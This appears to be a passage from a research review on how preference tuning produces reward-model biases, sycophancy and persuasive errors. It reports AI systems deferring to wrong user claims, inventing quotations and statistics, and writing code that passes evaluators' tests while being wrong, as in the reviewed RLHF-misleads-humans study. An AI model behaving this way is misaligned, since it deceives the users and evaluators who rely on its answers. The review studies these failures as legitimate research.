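| OffsetBias (reward model) | 77.5 | 84 | 62 | 28 |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98 | 50.5 | 27 | 55 |
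| Zephyr (implicit DPO reward) | 37.5 | 50 | 58 | 26.5 |

Six of the seven models strongly favoured bold text, but they were divided on emojis. OffsetBias, which is FsfairX after further training on data designed to remove other biases, prefers lists more strongly than FsfairX does. Nobody collected human ratings for these pairs, so the test cannot show whether the models overrate formatting compared with people. Unlike removing bold, removing a link also removes information.

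The same team tested how little biased data can create such a preference. They started with comparisons labelled by GPT-4 and deleted all the examples that contained lists or bold text. A reward model trained on the rest chose the list version in 51% of test pairs and the bold version in 57.5%. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected one was the same answer without it. Adding list pairs equal to 0.14% of the data raised the figure for lists to 71.5%, and adding 0.7%, at most about 500 pairs, raised it to 77.5%. Adding 0.7% bold pairs raised the figure for bold to 88%.

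So few pairs are enough partly because the researchers had removed all other evidence about formatting. The two answers in an added pair differ only in formatting, so the reward model can lower its loss on that pair only by scoring the formatting. Ordinary preference data also includes pairs in which the formatted answer loses, so a few hundred biased pairs would probably matter less there.

For the main policy experiment, the team trained a reward model with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. They then tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against it with ordinary DPO, iterative DPO and PPO, using 60,000 prompts for each. In ordinary DPO, the reward model scored all the answers once at the start. Iterative DPO ran in three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with fresh answers from the current policy each time. Iterative DPO and PPO, which both kept scoring fresh answers, produced more bold text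 and more lists than ordinary DPO. Iterative DPO needed only one round of 20,000 prompts to match the formatting levels that ordinary DPO reached with all 60,000.

The e^{βr} rule suggests one reason. Each round of the repeated method used the previous round's policy as its base, so an exact optimiser would add the same score gap to the log-odds of a list three times.

A separate test started with a Llama model that already used a lot of bold text and lists. DPO made both more common even when the reward model was trained on the cleaned data, with no biased pairs added. That reward model's 57.5% preference for bold was an earlier sign that deleting the formatted examples had not made it neutral.

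### Padding, jargon and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected the human ratings that the formatting test lacked. They studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For length, structure and jargon, they took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as one suggesting that modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used 100 questions about research on language processing, most of them written by people.

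GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote its answer to strengthen one feature. For length, the researchers told it to make the answer longer and change nothing else. Rewriting can have side effects, such as smoother prose. To separate these from the effect of the feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites instead of comparing the first with the original answer. In the paper's jargon example, exercise "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" in one version and "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" in the other.

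Three people judged each pair. Judging vagueness required expertise, so three of the paper's authors judged those pairs, although they knew what the study was testing. The team compared the majority votes with the choices of four reward models, all trained on a public collection called Skywork, and three judge models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The reward models chose the longer version in 60% of pairs, while people chose it in 34%. The reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 21% for people. Both the reward models and people chose the structured version about 90% of the time. The reward models picked sycophantic answers less often than people did, but the judge models picked them in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

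Reward models and humans can have similar overall rates and still disagree about individual pairs. The reward models went against the human majority in 39.4% of all pairs, and in more than half of those for jargon and vagueness. Some of this disagreement is noise in the human votes. The agreement score for length was 72%, and it would have been 67% if every vote had split two to one, so only about one vote in six was unanimous. The gap between 60% and 34% is better evidence than these individual disagreements that reward models overrate padding.

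Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer in a pair had list formatting, it won 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The labels lean in the same direction as the reward models on both features.

A simple lean in the training labels cannot explain why the reward models favoured length. Length's correlation with those labels was about the same as its correlation with people's choices on the rewritten pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter version. Averaged over all five features, the correlation with people's choices on the rewritten pairs was −0.12, and with the reward models' choices +0.36. The team did not retrain the reward models on data without the leans, so the link between data and bias is only a correlation, even for lists and jargon.

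To fix this, they tried counterfactual data augmentation. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as padding or jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. They then further trained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these edited pairs per feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' and people's rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed.

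Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. The 3-point fall for length and the rises of 4 points for sycophancy and 5 for structure are all well within the margin of error. The rises would make sense, though, because the reward models had not favoured flattery or lists more often than people did, and the new pairs lowered the scores of both anyway. When the team trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, the reward models' preference for the longer version fell from 60% to 45%, still well above people's 34%. The study did not tune a policy against the corrected reward models.

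### When is a longer answer better?

Longer answers are often better, so a labeller may have good reason to pick one. When Singhal and colleagues asked which of four mixtures a magnet can separate, the untuned model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The tuned model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and its much longer answer also discussed the other three options.

Comparing answers of equal length doesn't fully answer this objection. If tuning teaches a model to include a missing step, its answers get longer and move into a longer length band, so the whole improvement is counted as an effect of length. The 2% for WebGPT is the share of the reward gain that came without extra words. The other 98% could include useful detail as well as padding.

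In the experiment that rewarded only length, the simulated annotators must also have been responding to something else. On WebGPT, the longest of eight untuned answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons with ordinary untuned answers. PPO with the length reward produced shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, but they won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty blocks easy ways of adding words, such as repetition, and so pushes the policy towards more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the win rate was 53%.

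The rewritten pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* isolate padding more cleanly, because GPT-4o was told to add words and change nothing else. For the same reason, they cannot show how reward models score answers that are longer because they contain more information.

Another approach is to compare trained models whose answers have the same average length. Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, weakened the KL penalty, and compared the results with ordinary DPO models at matched lengths. Win rates improved by nearly 20% on the dialogues and 15% on the summaries, so the preference data evidently contained information about quality that ordinary DPO had learned less well. Length penalties can have side effects, however, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports overconfidence as one. Evaluators can also correct for length statistically. *Brevity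 is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that this raised one automatic benchmark's agreement with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

Balancing the training data is the most direct test of whether a reward model can learn anything besides length. Singhal and colleagues removed preference pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, the model tuned with the new reward model wrote 148-token answers, shorter than the untuned model's 203. Simulated annotators preferred these answers to ordinary PPO's 257-token answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, reward scores still correlated with length at 0.62 after balancing.

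On WebGPT, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The original reward model may have learned little besides length there, or the longer answers may really have been better and balancing removed that information. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

Answers may not get longer when the labels reward something other than helpfulness. A reward model that the same team trained on harmlessness judgements gave slightly higher scores to short answers, probably because refusals are short and safe, and PPO against it did not increase length. When Eisenstein and colleagues tuned a model to write summaries consistent with the source text, the summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

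## Do human ratings teach models to agree with their users?

People tend to like being told they are right, so one common explanation of sycophancy is that raters prefer answers that agree with the user, and preference tuning trains models to give such answers. Researchers disagree about how much of the behaviour this explains. In most of the data they have checked, raters do favour agreement, but only slightly, and the user is often right. Models also agree too much even before preference tuning begins.

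*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case that human raters are to blame for sycophancy. The Anthropic researchers wrote the SycophancyEval questions that Shapira and colleagues later used, and tried them on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five deferred to users. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Tentatively suggesting a wrong answer cut accuracy by up to 27%. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on poems and arguments that the user claimed to like. Human feedback was an obvious possible cause because the developers of all five had used it, but these results did not show that it was the cause.

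### What do raters reward?

To find out, the Anthropic team turned to the labels themselves. They took 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of rated dialogues. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted which answer the rater had chosen:

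$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i\, \phi_i\Big)$$

Here φᵢ is +1 if answer A has more of feature i than answer B, −1 if it has less, and 0 if there is no difference. The weight αᵢ measures how much the feature matters when the other 22 are equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

The most influential features each changed an answer's chance of winning by only about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among them, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped. The regression does not show whether raters prefer agreement or truthfulness when the two conflict.

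The team then optimised against the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. When they used it for best-of-N selection from up to 32 answers by an earlier Claude, feedback became more flattering. However, the selected answers adopted fewer of the user's wrong suggestions and repeated fewer of the user's factual mistakes, such as crediting a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, both flattering feedback and repeated mistakes increased. The same reward model can go with opposite results for repeated mistakes because the covariance in Shapira and colleagues' theorem depends on the base policy and the prompts as well as on the scores.

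Even where best-of-N reduced sycophancy, the reduction could have been larger. The researchers made a second version of the reward model by adding, before each dialogue, a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers. This version consistently picked less sycophantic answers than the original.

### Persuasive errors against plain corrections

Raters can only reward the truth if they can recognise it. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions, sorted into eight difficulty levels by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. For each misconception, they compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against a bare correction and a helpful correction that explained the mistake.

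Claude 2's reward model scored the persuasive error above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the helpful correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the error above the helpful correction 45% of the time. Five crowd workers without internet access compared each persuasive error with the helpful correction. They tended to choose the correction, but did so less often as the misconceptions got harder.

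The comparison was deliberately tough, since each persuasive error was the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another reward model. The 95% therefore reflects what strong optimisation could find more than how ordinary answers would fare. The bare corrections also gave no explanation, which a rater might reasonably mark down.

In another test, closer to what happens in training, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers per misconception and used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks were still sycophantic. A judge that always preferred the truth would have picked sycophantic answers about 25% of the time. So on roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

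### Advice that takes the user's side

Many questions to chatbots have no checkable answer. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, or protecting the user's self-image. A model can do this by validating the user's feelings, avoiding clear guidance or accepting a doubtful premise. On requests for advice, the 11 models they tested validated the user in 72% of answers on average, compared with 22% for human replies. When asked about the same personal conflict from each side in turn, the models told both people in 48% of cases that they were not in the wrong.

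The team then checked whether preferred answers did these things more often than rejected ones. They used answers to 1,445 advice questions from three preference datasets, and 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Behaviour | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Avoids clear guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
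| Accepts the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant but very small compared with the 50-point gap between models and people. GPT-4, rather than people, labeled UltraFeedback, one of the three advice datasets. The comparison also treats all validation the same, although someone who is grieving or frightened may need some.

There is stronger evidence that people like it when a model agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing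 a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or criticised their actions.

After the model endorsed them, participants in the live chats rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated the model's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to return to it. The effects on people's judgement of themselves were larger in the imagined conflicts. Some participants described the endorsing models as "objective" or "fair".

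These ratings are not preference labels, because each participant saw only one kind of reply and never chose between two. The alternative to a sycophantic reply was always a critical one, so part of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of being criticised. The researchers left out a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as approval. The results give a company that tunes on user satisfaction reason to expect more sycophancy, but the researchers did not train a model to test this.

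### Was the agreement deserved?

If a user correctly says that February has 29 days in a leap year, a rater who prefers the answer that agrees rewards accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the Meta team whose rubric experiment appeared above, built a grader to distinguish this kind of agreement from sycophancy and used it to audit human preference data in October 2026.

The grader is a judge model. It first labels each claim the user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of religion or values, or impossible to verify. It then rates the answer's agreeability on a seven-point scale, from a strong challenge (0) through a neutral reply (3) to explicit validation (6). If a claim calls for correction and the answer doesn't challenge it, the grader flags inappropriate agreement. For example, it would flag an answer that agrees that muscle turns into fat, but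 not one that confirms a correct claim about the length of February.

The grader matched the majority view among three of the researchers on 275 of 299 examples. It also matched expert judgements on 92.9% of 99 examples from a separate, hand-picked set. The second check covered only the yes-or-no flag, while the audit's main results use the seven-step scale.

The team audited three datasets. In HH-RLHF, paid crowd workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, real users voted. In Community Alignment, which was designed to study diverse values, annotators in five countries chose among four answers. The team kept only dialogues in which the user made a claim, which left about 42,000. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the one it beat, equally agreeable or less agreeable. The margin is the first figure minus the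 third.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result everywhere. In Community Alignment, the chosen answer was the single most agreeable of the four answers only 5.3% of the time. Two other judge models gave margins in the same direction.

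Breaking the margins down by the kind of claim shows where the lean comes from.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters strongly preferred agreement when the user was right and much less so when the user's moral claim was invalid, which is roughly how a good rater would behave. In Community Alignment, the preference for agreement reversed. But Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer most strongly when the user's moral claim was wrong. Their margin also rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, whereas in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

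Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the claim that raters generally prefer flattery is too broad. That seems right, although their data fit the earlier findings better than the conclusion might suggest. Sharma and colleagues had also found only a modest lean towards agreeing with users in HH-RLHF, alongside a preference for truth. The newer data mainly change how to interpret that lean, since much of what earlier studies counted as sycophancy may have been agreement with people who were right. The grader's mistakes could also hide some of the lean, because random errors on a seven-step scale would pull the margins towards zero.

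### Flattery in fifty thousand votes

Another large collection of votes comes from Prolific, which sells access to human raters and so has a commercial interest in showing that their judgement is sound. For Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, 23,707 people in Britain and the United States talked to two unnamed models about whatever they liked, then said which was better. The results up to June 2026 cover 51 models and about 50,000 decisive votes. AI judges scored the conversations for qualities such as sycophancy and how well the model achieved the user's goal.

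Across all the votes, being one standard deviation more sycophantic than its opponent multiplied a model's odds of winning by 1.33, which raises an even chance to 57%. But models that win more often for other reasons might also flatter more. After controlling for each model's overall strength, the multiplier fell to 1.12, or a 53% chance. Achieving the user's goal had a larger effect, with a multiplier of 1.28.

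Prolific attributes most of the pooled effect to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but sycophancy in weak models would make the pooled effect smaller, because weak models lose more often. The multiplier shrinks once model strength is held fixed, which suggests that the models that won more often were also somewhat more sycophantic by this measure.

The remaining 1.12 is the more useful number. The sycophancy score had almost no correlation with achieving the user's goal, and controlling for goal achievement did not change its effect, so people were not simply rewarding helpful answers that also sounded warm. Prolific interprets the results as evidence that the crowd rewards substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but also warns that a reward model trained on the pooled votes would learn a bonus for sycophancy more than twice its real size. Unlike the Meta grader, the analysis does not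 separate claims that deserved agreement from those that did not.

### Did models agree before anyone rated them?

If raters were the main source of sycophancy, it should grow with more preference tuning. One of the first large tests, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), found no clear change with the number of RLHF steps. The test gave models a short biography of a user with stated views on topics such as politics or philosophy, then asked a question on which the user had an opinion. Larger models echoed the user more often. At the largest size, the tuned models echoed the user more than the untuned one, but showed no trend with more RLHF steps. At 22 billion parameters, more steps if anything reduced the effect.

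Some AI safety researchers have argued that pre-training explains this result. Text that expresses a political view usually goes on expressing the same view, so a model that predicts text well will echo the user's views even without being rewarded for doing so. Better predictors would echo more, which fits the finding that larger models echo users more.

The reply is that pre-training is no longer independent of preference tuning. Since about 2023, the text that developers collect from the internet has included large numbers of conversations with ChatGPT. If RLHF made ChatGPT sycophantic, a newer model could learn sycophancy by imitating those conversations, and preference tuning would then increase it little further. On this view, human ratings still caused the newer model's sycophancy, but indirectly, through ChatGPT. Claude 2's training data ended in early 2023, probably too early to include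 many such conversations, and two forms of its sycophancy did grow during reinforcement learning. Training also seems to have increased sycophancy in OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed sycophancy through the training of three small models whose developers had released every stage. On the questions from Perez and colleagues, where 50% would mean no tendency to side with the user, the models agreed at these rates:

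| Model | Pre-trained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Only Tülu 3 became much more agreeable during preference tuning. OLMo 3's agreeableness rose most afterwards, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which didn't involve anyone's preferences. Across these questions and two other tests, preference tuning increased sycophancy in four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On one of the other tests, which used the *ELEPHANT* measures, supervised fine-tuning generally produced the largest jump.

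In the third test, users disputed correct answers with arguments that escalated from simple disagreement to citations. The pre-trained models abandoned 59 to 78% of their correct answers, more than after supervised fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues had found pre-trained models much firmer against a bare objection, so their firmness depends on the kind of pressure.

The study weakens the claim that preference tuning is the main source of sycophancy in these models, but it provides less evidence about human ratings. The developers of Tülu 3, for example, had GPT-4o label the preference pairs. Other preference-tuned models wrote much of the supervised fine-tuning data, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge could carry over the effects of earlier ratings. SmolLM3 already sided with the user 92% of the time before preference tuning, which left little room for an increase.

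Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the models that goes with agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly each training example produced it. Supervised fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning. They take this as evidence that most exposure to sycophancy happens there. But preference tuning learns from the difference between the two answers in a pair, and in all three families the preferred answers scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones.

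### Can a weak lean still have a strong effect?

The Meta audit's margins understate the preference for agreement because they include ties. Pairs of equally agreeable answers do not directly train a reward model to score agreement higher or lower. In the HH-RLHF pairs that were not tied, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time (35.5 wins for every 24.9 losses). In the muscle example, a similar rate of 62% raised agreement from 30% to 96% at β = 8.

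If the 59% applied to every untied pair and came entirely from agreement, the score gap would be 0.35. A policy that again started at 30% agreement would, after tuning, agree 64% of the time at β = 4 and 88% at β = 8. The lean in Community Alignment is smaller, at 52.5% of untied pairs. It would give a gap of 0.1, and agreement would rise to 49% at β = 8.

Averages like these mix prompts where agreement is right with prompts where it is wrong, and only the second kind matters for sycophancy. Assuming ties were as common among Chatbot Arena's invalid moral claims as in the rest of its data, the more agreeable answer won about 74% of the untied pairs for those claims. The score gap would then be about 1.06 points, and tuning with β = 1 would raise agreement from 30% to 55%. In Community Alignment, the margin on the same kind of claim is negative, so tuning should make the model less sycophantic.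 Tuning can therefore strongly amplify sycophancy even when the overall lean toward agreement is weak, if the score gap is positive on prompts that need a correction.

Even if raters reward agreement only when the user is right, a reward model may learn to favor agreement itself. This could happen when most users in a dataset are right, because agreeing answers will then tend to win, and the reward model may be unable to tell true claims from false ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they did not train any model on the three datasets, so their audit cannot show whether it happens or how much of the measured lean would remain in a trained policy. Their calculations describe the labels, and the calculations above also rely on an assumed β.

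### Does it matter who is rating?

In the misconception experiment, the crowd workers rated responses to someone else's mistaken belief, which Sharma and colleagues expected to make the ratings more reliable. If they are right, people who rate answers to their own prompts should give more sycophantic ratings, because their own opinions and choices are at stake.

The evidence for this conjecture is mixed. On invalid moral claims, the margin was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on their own conversations, and only +3.4 in HH-RLHF, where crowd workers were asked to imagine themselves as the user. But across all claims, HH-RLHF had the larger margin. The two datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions, any of which could explain the contrast.

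In the *Science* experiments by Cheng and colleagues, endorsement raised quality ratings by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale when people discussed their own conflicts, and by 0.64 and 0.90 points when they imagined someone else's. A personal stake did not make the preference stronger. But the live chats were longer and involved more ambiguous conflicts, and people in the imagined cases were also rating from the user's point of view. None of these studies ran a direct test, in which the person who wrote a prompt and a stranger judge the same two answers.

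The same person might also rate differently from one day to the next. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress or distress while rating could change which answers raters prefer, for example by making emotionally validating ones more appealing. This would differ from the usual sycophancy because an answer can be emotionally validating without agreeing with the user's beliefs.

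A lasting shift in raters' mood would bias the labels, while ordinary mood swings would mostly cancel out over many labels. For example, if rested raters chose the more soothing answer half the time and strained raters chose it 65% of the time, and 40% of the labels came from strained raters, the soothing answer would win 56% of comparisons. Checking whether raters agree might not reveal the problem, because people working under the same pressures could shift in the same direction.

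Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis and propose a way to test it. Most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparing chatbot answers. Workers may move between these jobs and still feel the strain of one while doing another, but public datasets rarely record what a rater saw earlier in the day, how long they had been working or when they last took a break.

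## Does preference tuning reward sounding right over being right?

A rater who knows that muscle cannot turn into fat can mark down an answer that says it can. But many answers concern things the rater doesn't know and has no time to look up, so the rater has to rely on signs that usually accompany good answers, such as a quoted source or a confident tone. Models can often learn to produce these signs more easily than they can learn to be right.

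Suppose raters rarely spot errors, so they pick a correct answer over a similar wrong one in only 55% of comparisons. Suppose they also pick an answer that quotes a statistic over one that doesn't 75% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, being correct then adds 0.2 to an answer's score and quoting a statistic adds 1.1. Exact tuning adds β times each gap to the log-odds, so β = 2 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5 and the odds of a quoted statistic by 9. If the base policy is right half the time and quotes statistics in 20% of its answers, right or wrong, accuracy rises to 60% and the share of answers with a statistic rises to 69%. But 69% of the wrong answers now quote a statistic too, up from 20%, so raters will find them harder to reject.

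Preference tuning can also reward fake citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that looking up the references exposes an answer that only looks sourced, but preference tuning usually leaves out this time-consuming step.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provided early evidence that overall ratings give accuracy little weight. One group of crowd workers rated answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked, and another group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The checkers agreed with each other least about factual errors. They also reported more factual errors when the researchers paired an answer with the wrong prompt, even though this doesn't change whether the answer's statements are true.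 A bad first impression probably affected their judgement of the facts.

### Wrong answers that more people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether tuning makes errors harder to catch. In the first task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. An evaluator with access to the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. An evaluator had ten minutes to judge whether the program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

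The researchers tuned two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, a specialised one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Evaluators in a pilot study had written two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Passing these tests had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for true correctness.

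The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired online and 10 students who knew Python well. They earned more for correct verdicts. For each task, they judged the model's outputs from before and after tuning on 250 questions, without knowing which version had written each output.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
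| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after tuning, so it compares results on the same questions. With the specialised reward model, evaluators did worse than chance after tuning. Evaluators' effort did not drop. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and after tuning they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests.

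The evaluators' comments help explain why they accepted more errors. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the tuned model's was more convincing. When asked about funding for open-access journals, it made up quotations full of economic figures, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". It also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. The untuned model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. The tuned model argued for one answer throughout, and its faulty causal reasoning was harder to notice.

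The tuned programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the untuned model's program passed 58.1% of the full test set, but its clear layout let evaluators see that it missed a condition. The tuned model's program passed only 32.6%, yet it passed all three tests that the evaluators wrote. Tuned programs also contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

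As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead. Accuracy rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the errors persuasive.

The change was also hard to detect from the model's internal activity. A probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but a similar probe did little better than chance on the tuned programming model.

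### What could the reward model see?

This experiment has a serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that training had cut the reading passages to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88% of the shortened examples as lacking the information needed to answer the question. Neither reward model received any of the passage, so their scores could not be based on whether an argument matched the text. In the critics' own runs of the original code, the tuned policy answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, A or B.

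The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving the full passages to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

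According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators cannot check everything either. But their paper had presented the set-up as standard practice without mentioning these limits. A developer who wanted correct answers would presumably let the reward model see the text.

Even so, the two sets of results are compatible. A reward model without access to the passage is an extreme case of a rater who cannot check an answer, and tuning against it improved the arguments but not the answers. When the reward model had the passage, tuning rewarded correct answers. The original experiment therefore supports the mechanism but gives little evidence of how strongly it operates in ordinary preference tuning.

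The criticism applies less strongly to the programming task, where the cuts affected roughly a third of the problems. However, the 384-token limit on the models' output may have encouraged dense code regardless of the reward. The critics did not rerun this task or any of the human evaluations, so nobody has tested whether the errors that remained at 72% accuracy were harder to catch than the untuned model's errors.

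### Do raters prefer confidence or dislike doubt?

Tone is one of the easiest signs of quality to change. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowd workers marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which the crowd workers and the researchers each found a factual error.

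| Style | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which had the most errors according to the researchers. If everything the workers marked was a real error, they caught more than half of the errors in cautious answers but fewer than one in ten in assertive ones. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and knew what they were testing, so the exact figures are uncertain. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

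Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, so preference tuning could favour an assertive tone. The study has only preliminary evidence that this happens. Llama 2, tuned with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same rated quality, but the two models differed in many other ways.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same preference in four public datasets of comparisons and found instead that raters mildly preferred plain statements to both emphatic certainty and hedging. Phrases such as "I'm certain" appeared in 2.72% of preferred texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. Hedges such as "I think" or "maybe" appeared in 4.47% and 5.02% respectively.

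A reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger preference. On questions about a country's capital, it gave plain replies an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between plain and hedged replies means the plain reply would be preferred more than 99% of the time. The test used opening phrases such as "I think it's", so the scores may not apply to full answers. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the untuned models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the RLHF models did the reverse.

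Removing hedges matters because people treat plain statements as confident ones. In a trivia game, Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI agent's answer or look it up, showing them only how the answer began. They relied on plain and emphatic answers about 90% of the time, and chose to look up hedged ones about as often. In a longer version, another group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. Over the next 30 questions, where the agent's tone was a reliable guide, they made the right choice 86% of the time, compared with 98% for people who had instead seen an underconfident agent.

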